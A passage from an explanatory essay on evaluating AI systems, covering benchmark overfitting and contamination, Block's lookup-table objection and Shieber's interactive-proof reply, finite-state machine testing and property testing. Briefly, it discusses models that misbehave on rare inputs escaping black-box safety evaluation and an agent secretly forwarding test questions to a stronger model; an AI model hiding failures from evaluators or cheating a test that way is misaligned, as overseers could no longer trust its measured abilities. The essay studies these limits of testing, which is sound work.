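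Both remedies also need someone to hold the answers and control access to them, so neither works for a benchmark that anyone can download with its answers. A developer can run such a benchmark thousands of times in private and publish a score without disclosing how many attempts came before it.

A public dataset stays the same while developers adapt their systems to it, learning more about the test with every attempt. Blum and Hardt write this as *f*ₜ = *A*(*f*₁, *R*₁, …, *f*ₜ₋₁, *R*ₜ₋₁), where *f*ₜ is the next system, the *R*s are the scores of earlier ones and *A* is the developer's way of choosing. In an interactive test, such as an oral examination, the examiner adapts instead, choosing each question based on the earlier answers.

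### Why rankings often survive

Years of heavy use have sometimes done surprisingly little harm, although this theory describes how it can. The best-known evidence is in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Besides the ImageNet test described earlier, the researchers rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, and found drops of 3% to 15%. They divided each drop into an adaptivity gap, caused by tuning to the old images, a distribution gap, caused by differences between the old and new collections, and random sampling error. The sampling error on the new ImageNet test was at most about one point, too small to explain the drop.

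The drop was smaller for newer models, which counts against tuning as the cause. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, each extra point on the original ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the figure was about 1.7. Recht and colleagues also reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new images they had collected. This supports their view that the new images were slightly harder, although comparing models would not detect overfitting that affected them all equally.

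Competitions provide similar evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had seen the same in one competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, where the gaps between public and final scores were small enough to be due to chance. But only the final ranking decides who wins a Kaggle competition, so competitors gain little by overfitting to the public one. A company that advertises a benchmark result has more to gain from overfitting, because it benefits directly from the public score.

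Blum and Hardt suggest one reason for the good results. If people use the test set only to check whether a new system clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule, and they learn little about individual answers. The majority-vote attack works by exploiting tiny differences in score that most people would ignore.

A ranking can also stay correct when every score is wrong, as with shared contamination, if the errors differ less between models than their abilities do. On ImageNet, developers mostly trained on the same images and competed to find better methods, which tended to keep the errors similar. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an experiment in which six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them on a different collection, ImageNot. Finer comparisons were less stable, and the gaps between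 models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels for each image.

### Does this hold for language models?

Language-model developers choose their own training data, so one model may have had far more preparation for a benchmark than another. Some of this preparation is contamination. In the studies described earlier, contamination usually did not change rankings, but it moved one heavily contaminated model from first place to last.

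Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using any test items. They might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data because MMLU uses that format, or school mathematics problems because GSM8K consists of them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They do not regard it as cheating, since the model may learn something useful, but it makes comparisons misleading if one model has had the practice and another hasn't.

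"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares language models before and after they all receive the same additional training on tasks relevant to the test. Before this training, newer models scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power. Afterwards, that advantage largely disappeared, so part of the original ranking had reflected how well developers had prepared their models for this kind of test.

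These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, but the reasoning applies wherever models' preparation for a test differs. The stability of the ImageNet rankings is therefore weak evidence that a language-model leaderboard ranks models correctly. Equal preparation makes the comparison fairer for a researcher who wants to know which model is the better starting point, but a buyer who will use the model as it comes may care more about its performance without the extra training.

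### Does optimisation use up a benchmark?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that benchmark validity is a resource that AI progress and optimisation deplete, so that someone has to keep paying to replace it. In their model, a system's score is:

score = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

A benchmark score reflects the system's true quality, systematic bias and random noise, and the noise grows as the benchmark's validity falls. Each question adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, and it adds less as developers optimise for it or it leaks into training data. Easy questions therefore lose their value first, and replacing them takes harder questions, which only a few experts can write.

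The model assumes this depletion and does not measure it. Its data come from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, pay relative to workers' main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that difficult evaluation work is expensive, but the data don't measure how quickly a benchmark loses validity.

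The model also uses one quantity for two different problems. The first is that when every leading system solves nearly all of GSM8K, the test can no longer show which is best. If the systems solved the problems without shortcuts, though, their scores are still good evidence that they can do grade-school mathematics. The second problem, optimisation that raises scores without raising ability, is worse because the scores then certify more ability than the systems have. Such optimisation also tends to bias scores upwards. The formal result about falling validity doesn't cover this, because it considers only noise and holds the bias fixed.

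The idea of a limited resource fits a secret test set better. The reusable holdout has a literal budget, which developers use up as they learn about the answers from their scores. How fast they use it up depends on how much each score reveals, which helps explain how ImageNet could rank models well after nearly a decade of use. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret, replacing them regularly and publishing the procedures for writing and checking them. Secrecy slows down how quickly developers learn the answers, but it also stops outsiders from searching the questions for shortcuts, which researchers were able to do with the Winograd sentences.

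### Can any finite test cover changed conditions?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a broader objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They describe a static benchmark as a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, meaning a population of possible questions with set frequencies. A high score shows that a system does well on that distribution, but it "cannot, by construction", show that the system will do well when the distribution changes. They make this argument as part of a larger case that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but they acknowledge that the failings of benchmarks don't prove that claim.

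Logically, no finite test can guarantee how a system will perform under different conditions, and a benchmark score is no exception. Two systems can give identical answers to every question an examiner asks and then differ on the next one, whether the examiner wrote the questions in advance or in response to the answers. An agent that handles an interactive shopping website perfectly today may fail when the site changes its layout.

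Fixed datasets can show more than the argument suggests, if "show" means give evidence rather than prove. They can include deliberate changes, such as the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and researchers can compare results across several datasets. The ImageNet rankings did predict rankings on other collections of images. Such predictions also assume that the new conditions resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter, as do predictions from interactive evaluations. An interactive evaluator can choose changes based on what the system has just done, so it may test more relevant ones, but it can still test only some of them.

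But a single breakdown under a new condition is enough to show that a system isn't reliable under all of them. Landgrebe and Smith therefore expect that constantly renewed tests, with material kept out of training, would expose the limits of AI systems. They also doubt that anyone can design a test of reliability under changing conditions that does not become a target for optimisation. The simplest form of Goodhart's law also applies to interactive evaluators. If a developer interviews 20 equally able variants and releases the one with the highest mark, that mark will be too high by the same 1.87 standard errors on average, provided the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed.

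## Could a system pass by memorising, and does questioning rule that out?

A system can pass a public test by memorising the answers, as one very small language model did with 200 science questions. A list of the right answers to MMLU's 14,079 four-choice questions takes up only about 3.5 kilobytes, at two bits per question. Memorising is much harder when the examiner can ask anything, but some philosophers argue that it is still possible in principle, and that a conversation therefore cannot prove that a machine is intelligent.

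In 1956, the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy objected to Turing's test on the grounds that a machine could in principle store a response to every possible input (recounted in Shieber, 2006, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*). Such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without doing what people usually mean by the word. The philosopher Ned Block worked out the objection in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

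### Block's machine

Block imagines an hour-long typed conversation. People can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it and types the next sentence from one of them. It searches again after each new remark. A more compact version stores the conversations as a tree, with a branch for everything the examiner could say and one reply on each branch.

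Follow-up questions would not expose this machine, because the tree has a branch for every follow-up. A longer test would not help either, since for any fixed length there is a big enough tree. Yet Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because there is a person at the other end. The only difference is that the programmers finished their thinking before the test began.

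Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, so no pattern of answers can guarantee it. Philosophers often call the example "Blockhead", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that many people present it as a knockdown objection to Turing. The machine would have to be absurdly large. Its size does not affect a claim about what is logically possible, but it matters a great deal to someone testing a real system, who wants to know whether memorising plausibly explains the answers.

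### Interactive proofs

Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) replies to Block with an idea from the theory of computation. An ordinary mathematical proof is a written argument that others check. In an interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, a verifier asks a prover partly random questions. Good answers convince the verifier that the prover's claim is true, with a small and known chance of error.

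Shieber's example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Trying every relabelling is hopeless when there are thousands of points. Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs, *G*₀ and *G*₁, are not isomorphic. The verifier can test the claim in three steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose *G*₀ or *G*₁, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph and sends the result to the prover.
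2. The prover says which graph the shuffled copy came from.
3. The verifier accepts the answer if it matches the coin.

If the claim is true, the shuffled copy matches only one of the graphs, so a prover who can compare graphs will always answer correctly. If the claim is false, the copy matches both graphs and contains no information about the coin, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all *k* rounds is 1 in 2^*k*, or about 1 in 1,000 after 10 rounds and 1 in a million after 20.

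The test works because the coin tosses are secret. A prover who knew them could give perfect answers even about two isomorphic graphs. Anyone can likewise choose the tosses themselves and make up a transcript full of right answers, so an interactive proof convinces only the person who ran it.

This protocol needs fresh, secret questions, but the verifier does not have to adapt them to earlier answers. The verifier could toss all the coins beforehand, keep the results secret and send the prover *k* shuffled graphs at once. A prover with a false claim would still have only a 1 in 2^*k* chance of success.

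### From a sample to a general capacity

To answer Block, Shieber first has to show that success in some conversations is good evidence of success in others. This is the same kind of inference as going from 1,000 arithmetic problems to a larger population of problems. Shieber considers every sequence of remarks that an examiner could make, and says that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to more than half of them. The examiner draws *k* sequences at random and passes the system if it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters. A system without the general capacity then has less than this chance of passing:

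e^(−*k*/16)

The formula is a Chernoff bound, a close relative of Hoeffding's inequality. It gives about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. For 300 conversations it gives e^(−18.75), or about 7 in a billion, though Shieber's papers of 2006 and 2007 both mistakenly give about 1 in 10^10. At the corrected rate, there could be around 50 false passes if all of humanity took the test, whereas Shieber expects none.

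The mistake does not weaken the argument, because the true chance is far smaller than either figure. If a system responds sensibly to exactly half of all sequences, each conversation is like a fair coin toss, and the exact binomial chance of more than 225 successes in 300 conversations is less than 1 in 10^18. Even with 100 conversations, the chance of more than 75 successes is about 1 in 11 million, compared with the formula's 1 in 500.

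The thresholds are also adjustable. Someone who thinks a general capacity should cover 80% of all sequences can raise the pass mark and run more conversations. The pass mark only has to stay below the rate that people achieve, since even intelligent people occasionally say something that doesn't make sense.

### Why the table would not fit

This result doesn't exclude Block's machine, which would respond sensibly to every sequence. Shieber excludes it by considering how much it would have to store. The storage needed for replies in 300 particular conversations grows roughly in proportion to their length, but the storage needed for half of all possible conversations grows exponentially, because each extra character multiplies the number of possible conversations.

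Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character. Each further character therefore doubles the number of plausible texts, so there are about 2^*n* plausible texts of *n* characters. A table of the same size that covers only half of the texts can handle conversations only one character longer, and one that covers one in a thousand gains only about ten characters.

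Shieber then estimates how much any table could hold. The smallest region that could store a bit is roughly a cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, the scale at which physicists expect space to fluctuate. Dividing the volume of the universe into such cubes gives about 10^184 bits, which Shieber raises to 10^200 to be safe. The number of plausible texts passes 10^200 at about 664 characters, which Shieber rounds to 670. A text of that length has about 140 words and takes less than a minute to speak. If the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1,000, the limit would still be about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of speech.

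Strictly speaking, only the examiner's words should count, because the table needs just one reply to each remark. If the two sides talk equally, the limit for the whole conversation is a little over a minute. For real systems it is much shorter. By the same calculation, a one-terabyte language model could hold a table for only about 43 characters of questioning.

A table the size of the universe would also be useless in conversation, because a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounts for this delay. Without the delay, the longest test that a table could pass is 36.6 seconds. If the reply has to arrive before the test ends, the limit falls to about 27 seconds, however large or old the universe is. A machine with a one-mile radius that stored a terabit per cubic centimetre would last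 less than six seconds. Shieber's 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits the one-mile machine better than the theoretical maximum.

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but argues that it gives no practical reason to doubt a system that passes the Turing test. He does not claim to have shown that whatever passes is intelligent. His argument seems right for a pure table. Block had suggested that the machine's tapes could fit into something the size of a head if matter were infinitely divisible somewhere, as it might be. Shieber replies that, under current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information even if matter is infinitely divisible.

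### What the argument needs

Shieber calls the interactive proof a metaphor or analogy for the Turing test and says the argument is not formal. In the graph protocol, the chance of error follows from the coin tosses alone, whereas in the conversation test it depends on drawing a random sample from all possible conversations. Real examiners don't sample at random but ask whatever occurs to them.

"All possible conversations" is also hard to define. Suppose the examiner chose every character at random. Nearly every message would be gibberish, so a program that always replied "Sorry, I don't understand" would almost always respond sensibly. The sample has to favour things that people might say. But people open conversations in similar ways, so a modest table could handle a good share of very short ones. The estimate of one bit per character is an average over ordinary English, and it works better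 for long conversations than for greetings.

The calculation assumes that the examiner draws each sequence independently. Someone could therefore write all the sequences in advance, keep them secret and read them out during the test, whatever the system said. This secret passive dataset would support the same conclusion. Shieber mentions in a footnote that a real judge would use earlier conversations to design later ones, and that this could "lead to dramatically smaller rates of error, in theory", but the argument neither proves this nor relies on it.

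Fresh questions are not enough if the system can get outside help. Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at the same time by passing each judge's messages to the other. The program has memorised nothing and has no conversational ability of its own, yet both judges have a sensible conversation. An AI agent with internet access could likewise forward its questions to a stronger model, so the examiner also has to control what the system can reach during the test.

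### Between a table and understanding

A program can be small and still rely on shortcuts. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code, by Block's count. It searched the user's message for key words, and if it found "father", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it, but Block thought that a larger collection of such tricks, combined with a few conversation trees, might do as well as most people.

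Random sampling does not expose a shortcut that works on most of the population. The word cues that helped RoBERTa with the Winograd sentences, for example, took little storage and worked on sentences it had never seen. Shieber's final step, which infers intelligence from a compact general capacity, is therefore an extra assumption. It is most plausible if memorising was the only thing wrong with Block's machine.

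McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that a few tricks could turn a lookup table into a working program. Even if each of the examiner's messages has at most 500 characters and consists mostly of 10,000 common words, there are about 10^367 possible messages. With 50 exchanges, this makes 10^18,350 conversations. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, but the difference does not affect the argument.) One trick, storing the examiner's name once instead of adding a separate branch for every possible name, saves many branches but hardly reduces a number of that size.

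McDermott argues that anyone who shrank the table enough to fit into a computer would have to deal with grammar, meaning and how conversations move between topics. These are ordinary problems of AI research, so it would no longer be clear why the solutions should count as tricks. McDermott was confident in 2013 that no chatbot could pass the test. Language models have since passed as human in some experiments. They are far too small to be Block's table, but their size doesn't settle how much they rely on shortcuts.

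McDermott also questions whether the table would lack intelligence. Suppose someone writes an intelligent program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. Software engineers often speed up programs by working out results in advance. Here, they could calculate the program's reply to every possible first remark, then to every possible second remark, and so on until the hour runs out. The result would be Block's table, which would give the same answers as the original program. McDermott sees no step at which the intelligence would have disappeared.

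Working out the replies means running the model through every possible conversation, so the thinking may just have taken place earlier. McDermott rejects a table that actors make by playing out every conversation, arguing that it would only transmit the actors' thoughts after a delay. The same objection seems to apply to a table made by running the model.

Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the table against people who say that no computer could ever pass a strong Turing test. People judge each other to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, which Aaronson generously puts at 10^20 bits. A table of all conversations up to that length would be finite, so a computer could in principle use it to pass. Anyone who thinks machines cannot pass therefore has to argue about efficiency. They might claim, for example, that every program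 that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table does, but Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this.

Other writers take efficiency as a sign of a mind, arguing that a compact program could pass only if it represented concepts and could learn and reason. On this view, two programs could give identical answers and only the compact one would be conscious. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. An evaluator can accept the weaker claim that a small program with a wide range of good answers must be exploiting some regularity in the questions. Determining whether that regularity amounts to understanding or to a cue like RoBERTa's requires further tests, with questions on which understanding and reliance on a cue would lead to different answers.

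### The imitation game between machines

In a recent version of Turing's test, the examiner is also a program. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, define a game for any two agents, *A* and *B*. A copy of *B* talks to an unknown partner, which has an equal chance of being another copy of *B* or an *A* with instructions to imitate *B*. *A* passes if

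P(*B* identifies its partner correctly) ≤ 1/2 + *ε*

where *ε* is the advantage over guessing that the test allows. A stronger definition would require *A* to respond like *B* in every possible context, but there may be infinitely many contexts to check. The game avoids this problem by letting the examiner choose which ones to try.

A single memorised fact can determine whether *A* passes. Suppose every copy of *B* stores the same password and asks its partner for it. Without the password, *A* fails no matter how capable it is. In a variant of the game, *A* may question a copy of *B* beforehand, so it can learn the password and then pass perfectly, although its abilities have not changed.

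The complexity-theoretic variant limits this preparation to *n* rounds and replaces the fixed *ε* with a function *ε*(*n*). *A* counts as able to imitate *B* if *ε*(*n*) is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*. Mitropolsky and colleagues consider this the part of their work closest to Shieber's, but *n* and Shieber's *k* count different things. Shieber's *k* is the number of tests, and more tests make a lucky pass less likely. Here, *n* is the number of rounds the imitator gets for learning about its target. A larger *n* tends to help the imitator, while more rounds for the examiner tend to make it easier to detect.

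The researchers ran 2,160 of the basic games between nine language models available in April 2026. The resulting ranking broadly matched those from standard benchmarks, although the games used no fixed questions. A low score did not always mean a lack of ability. Examiners asked about mathematics, science or logic in many games, but they asked about style and identity even more often, so a capable model could fail just because of how it sounded.

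For five pairs of models, the researchers also varied the number of rounds from one to eight. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's success rate as examiner rose from 40% with one round to 90% with three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, rarely caught Gemini no matter how many rounds it had. When Gemini prepared by asking a copy of Claude one question, it imitated Claude successfully every time, but for the pairs in general, further preparatory questions did not reliably help.

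Extra rounds let Claude ask more questions and also follow up more often on Gemini's answers. The experiment did not include an examiner that asked the same number of questions, all written in advance, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from following up.

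## What can an adaptive questioner find out that a preset list cannot?

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have studied the value of following up on answers with the help of machines simple enough to describe completely. These finite-state machines have a limited number of internal states, and the current state and the input alone determine the output and the next state. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push then lets one person through and locks it again.

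Edward Moore set out the basic testing problem in a 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments, as Lee and Yannakakis recount in *Conformance Testing*. The tester sends inputs to a sealed machine and sees only the outputs. The test is preset if the tester chooses all the inputs beforehand, and adaptive otherwise.

No finite test, preset or adaptive, can rule out every fault. Lee and Yannakakis point out that for any sequence of inputs, someone could easily construct a faulty machine that gives the right outputs throughout, so testers have to assume a limit on the number of states the machine has.

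Even with a limit, the search can take impractically long. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* gives the example of a combination lock with *n* states, which opens only after the right sequence of *n* − 1 inputs. With *d* possible inputs there are *d*^(*n* − 1) combinations, so a lock with ten possible digits and seven states has a million. The tester may have to try them all, and using earlier results to choose the next attempt does not help, because a wrong combination gives no hint about the right one.

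*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a similar limit for AI models. If a model misbehaves on a randomly scattered fraction *ε* of inputs and behaves normally on the rest, an examiner with *m* questions has at most an *mε* chance of finding a failure, even if every question depends on the earlier answers. With 1,000 questions and one bad input in a million, the chance is at most 1 in 1,000. Adapting the questions can help only if the answers give some clue to where the failures are.

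### When a question changes the machine

Adaptivity matters most when asking a question can destroy the information the tester wants. Suppose a tester has a complete description of a four-state machine but doesn't know its current state. The machine accepts the inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, and the table gives its output and next state for each state and input.

| Current state | Input *a* | Input *b* | Input *c* |
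|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, stays in 1 | 0, stays in 1 | 0, stays in 1 |
| 2 | 0, stays in 2 | 1, stays in 2 | 0, moves to 1 |
| 3 | 1, stays in 3 | 0, stays in 3 | 0, stays in 3 |
| 4 | 1, stays in 4 | 0, moves to 3 | 1, stays in 4 |

Input *a* shows whether the machine is in state 1 or 2, or in state 3 or 4, without changing its state. Input *b* distinguishes state 1 from state 2 but merges states 3 and 4: from either one, the machine outputs 0 and ends up in state 3, so no later input can reveal which of the two it was in. Input *c* distinguishes state 3 from state 4 but merges states 1 and 2 in the same way.

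No preset sequence can identify every starting state. Input *a* alone never distinguishes state 1 from state 2, so the sequence has to include *b* or *c*. If *b* comes before *c*, it merges states 3 and 4, and if *c* comes first, it merges states 1 and 2. An adaptive tester needs only two inputs. The tester applies *a*, then *b* if the output was 0 or *c* if it was 1, because the first output shows which of the two destructive inputs is safe.

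*Testing finite-state machines* (Lee and Yannakakis, 1994) compares adaptive and preset tests for finite-state machines in general. If an adaptive test can identify the starting state of a machine with *n* states, one can do so in at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs, or 4,950 for 100 states, and a computer can find that test efficiently. The same machine may have no preset test that identifies its starting state, or the shortest one may be exponentially long. Determining whether a preset test exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that there is one.

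For some machines, neither a preset nor an adaptive test can always identify the starting state. For example, a machine might have three states and two inputs, where one input merges states 1 and 2 and the other merges states 2 and 3. The tester has to start with one of these inputs, and either may make it impossible to tell which state the machine started in.

### Copies and resets

These difficulties disappear if the tester has several copies of the machine, all in the same starting state. With two copies of the four-state machine, the tester can give *a* and then *b* to one copy, and *c* to the other. The three outputs are 000 for state 1, 010 for state 2, 100 for state 3 and 101 for state 4. The tester can choose both sequences beforehand, but this takes three inputs instead of two.

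The same approach works for any machine in which no two states behave identically. Lee and Yannakakis explain that at most *n* − 1 separate sequences, each at most *n* − 1 inputs long, are enough to tell all *n* states apart. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) says that a program that works out a machine's structure by testing it can likewise use separate queries if no single sequence identifies a state. Adaptive sequences may still reduce the number of queries, so *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) suggests them as an optimisation.

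Engineers more often want to know whether a machine matches its specification, a complete description of how it should behave. If they can reliably reset the machine to a known initial state, a preset test is enough. The tester first checks that the machine has all the states in the specification, and then tests each transition, meaning each combination of a state and an input:

1. Reset the machine and apply the inputs that should bring it to that state.
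2. Apply the input and check the output.
3. Apply a sequence that distinguishes the correct next state from others.
4. Repeat these steps with the other distinguishing sequences.

A machine with *n* states and *p* possible inputs has *pn* transitions. Testing each one takes up to *n* − 1 runs of at most about 2*n* inputs, so the whole test takes on the order of *pn*³ inputs. A machine that passes must match the specification exactly if it has no more states than the specification. If it could have *k* extra states, the number of inputs grows by a factor of *p*^*k*, because the extra states might form a combination lock.

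A tester needs adaptivity when testing changes the subject and the tester cannot undo the change. For a known machine of limited size that the tester can copy or reset, adaptivity only saves effort, though it may save a great deal.

### How much effort following up can save

Suppose a system adds numbers correctly up to some length and fails at every greater length. A tester knows that the shortest failing length is between 1 and 1,024 digits, and first tries 512. If the answer is right, the shortest failing length is between 513 and 1,024 digits. If it is wrong, that length is between 1 and 512. Each question halves the range, so ten questions find the exact length. Adaptive exams based on item response theory, a statistical model of ability and difficulty, save questions in a similar way.

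A preset list would need 1,023 questions, one for every length except the last. If it left out 700 digits, it could not distinguish a system that first fails at 700 from one that first fails at 701. But the tester can get most of the saving by looking at the answers once, partway through. A first batch of 31 evenly spaced lengths narrows the range to 32 possibilities, and a second batch of 31 identifies the exact length, for a total of 62 questions.

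Halving the range works only if difficulty rises steadily with length. A system might fail at 300 digits but succeed from 301 to 800. After a right answer at 512, the tester would never try 300, while the full list would expose the failure. Occasional slips can also mislead the tester. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of doing so, all ten answers are reliable only about 60% of the time. Asking five different sums at each length and going by the majority raises this to about 99%, but takes 50 questions.

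If questions leave the subject unchanged, choosing them based on earlier answers can save only a limited number of questions. An adaptive test that asks *q* yes-or-no questions is a tree containing at most 2^*q* − 1 questions, and a preset list could include all of them. For ten questions, the maximum is 1,023, as in the arithmetic example.

The tree of questions for an open conversation is far too large to write out, for the same reason that Block's tree is. If each answer could take a thousand forms, each calling for a different follow-up, covering all ten rounds would need about 10^27 questions.

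### Choosing questions without following up

An examiner can also gain a lot by choosing questions well, even before seeing any answers. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, has exact results on this. The tester examines an unknown function that assigns a yes-or-no label to every input. It must decide whether the function has a certain property or is far from having it, meaning that at least a fraction *ε* of the labels would have to change. The tester must be right at least two-thirds of the time.

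*Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) compares three kinds of access. A passive tester gets the labels of random inputs. A tester with a pool sees a large collection of random inputs and chooses which ones to label. The most generous kind of access lets the tester construct any input. Testing from a pool, which the paper calls "active", doesn't have to be adaptive.

One example is a function that labels every number between 0 and 1 "yes" or "no". It is a union of *d* intervals if the numbers labelled "yes" form at most *d* unbroken stretches. The tester picks pairs of numbers very close together and counts how often their labels differ. A union of *d* intervals has at most 2*d* ends, so few pairs have an end between them and few differ. A function that is far from a union of *d* intervals switches between "yes" and "no" more often, so more pairs differ.

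When the tester picks pairs from a pool, it needs on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ labels, no matter how large *d* is. That number can still be large. If *ε* is 0.1, 1/*ε*⁴ is 10,000.

The useful pairs of numbers are less than about 1/*d* apart. Among *m* random numbers there are about *m*²/2 pairs, so a passive tester has to label on the order of √*d* numbers before any pair is likely to be that close. A tester that chooses which numbers to label also needs a pool of on the order of √*d* numbers, but it needs labels for only a few of them. This saves money when inputs are cheap and labels are expensive, as when experts have to grade a system's answers.

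Balcan and colleagues note that none of their testing methods needs earlier labels to choose later inputs. The methods need fewer labels only because they pick informative pairs, which someone building a fixed dataset can do too. The Winograd sentences use a similar idea, since changing one word in a sentence changes the right answer.

Choosing inputs from a pool does not always help. A dictator function takes *n* on-off switches as input and copies one of them, like a loan program that collects hundreds of facts about an applicant but bases its decision on just one. Testing whether a function is a dictator takes on the order of log *n* labels, whether the tester receives random inputs or picks them from a pool. With too few labels, any pattern of answers fits about as many of the *n* dictators as chance would predict, so the tester cannot tell a dictator from a random function.

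A tester who can construct inputs needs only on the order of 1/*ε* labels, regardless of *n*. For example, the tester can take two random inputs, *x* and *y*, and construct a third in which each switch is on exactly when it is on in both. A dictator outputs "yes" for the new input exactly when it outputs "yes" for both *x* and *y*. A similar check uses an input in which each switch is on if it is on in exactly one of *x* and *y*. The only functions that always pass both checks are dictators and the function that always outputs "no", which is easy to exclude. A pool would rarely contain the inputs for these checks, because there are 2^*n* possible inputs.

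For a million switches, log₂ *n* is about 20, so using a pool requires few extra labels in this case. In *On Active and Passive Testing*, Alon, Hod and Weinstein (2018) found larger differences for other properties. The table shows how the number of labels grows when *ε* is fixed. A symmetric function depends only on how many switches are on, and a linear function depends on whether the number of switches that are on in some group is odd or even.

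| Property | Random inputs | Inputs chosen from a pool | Constructed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of *d* intervals | √*d* | Constant | Constant |
| Symmetric | *n*^(1/4) | Constant | Constant |
| Dictator | log *n* | log *n* | Constant |
| Linear | *n* | *n*/log *n* | Constant |

A tester with a pool can test for symmetry by picking two inputs with the same number of switches on and checking whether their labels match. For linearity, the useful comparisons are between inputs built from one another, such as *x*, *y* and a third input in which a switch is on only if it is on in exactly one of *x* and *y*. A pool seldom contains such a trio. With 1,000 switches, a passive tester needs roughly 1,000 labels and a tester with a pool needs on the order of 100. A tester who constructs inputs needs a number of labels that does not depend on the number of switches.

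The tester can write all the inputs for these checks before seeing any labels, so the benefit comes from the freedom to construct inputs and doesn't require adaptivity. Benchmark writers could therefore get some of the same benefit by writing groups of related questions whose answers have to be consistent. But such questions are not a random sample, so the simple margin of error for average performance would no longer apply to the score.

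### What carries over to language models?

The methods for checking finite-state machines need a complete specification, and most uses of language models don't have one. A turnstile's correct behaviour fits in a small table, but nobody has written one for good legal advice. Testers can still check narrower requirements, such as getting sums right or never revealing a password.

The limit on the number of states also helps little. A language model's next reply can depend on the whole conversation so far, so each possible history may act as a different state, and the number of histories grows exponentially with length. This makes a test that takes on the order of *pn*³ inputs impractical, and no practical test can rule out a combination lock somewhere among those histories.

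Language models may also give different replies to the same question. Yannakakis explains that when a machine moves between states at random, a tester who can reliably reset it can repeat the tests until the chance of finding a fault approaches certainty. Rarer faults take more repetitions. If the right question triggers a fault only once in 1,000 runs, the tester has to ask it about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

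The results about copies and resets carry over better. A tester can usually start a new conversation with the same model, or copy a transcript into two conversations and ask a different question in each. Asking one question therefore does not prevent the tester from trying another, whereas input *b* did in the four-state machine. Follow-up questions are still useful because they let the tester explore a huge tree of possible conversations without writing out every branch.

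Agents can make lasting changes outside the conversation. If a tester asks an agent to tidy a mailbox and the agent deletes some messages, the tester can no longer find out how it would have answered those messages. The tester can restore the mailbox from a saved copy, but a test with real customers can't be reset. The tester then gets only one run, and a question that seemed harmless on a preset list may invalidate the next one.

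## Do systems score differently when the same material is made interactive?

Several research teams have turned questions from fixed datasets into conversations and compared the scores. Most systems score lower in conversation, often by 20 points or more, although some kinds of conversation make little difference and a few raise scores.

The comparison works only if both versions use the same items. *DistressBench* (2026) tests how well language models support people in a crisis. Scores averaged 0.742 on its 299 single-turn tasks and 0.685 on its 419 multi-turn tasks. But these were different tasks, so the multi-turn ones may have been harder or had stricter marking criteria, and the paper does not attribute the gap to conversation.

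### People using a chatbot

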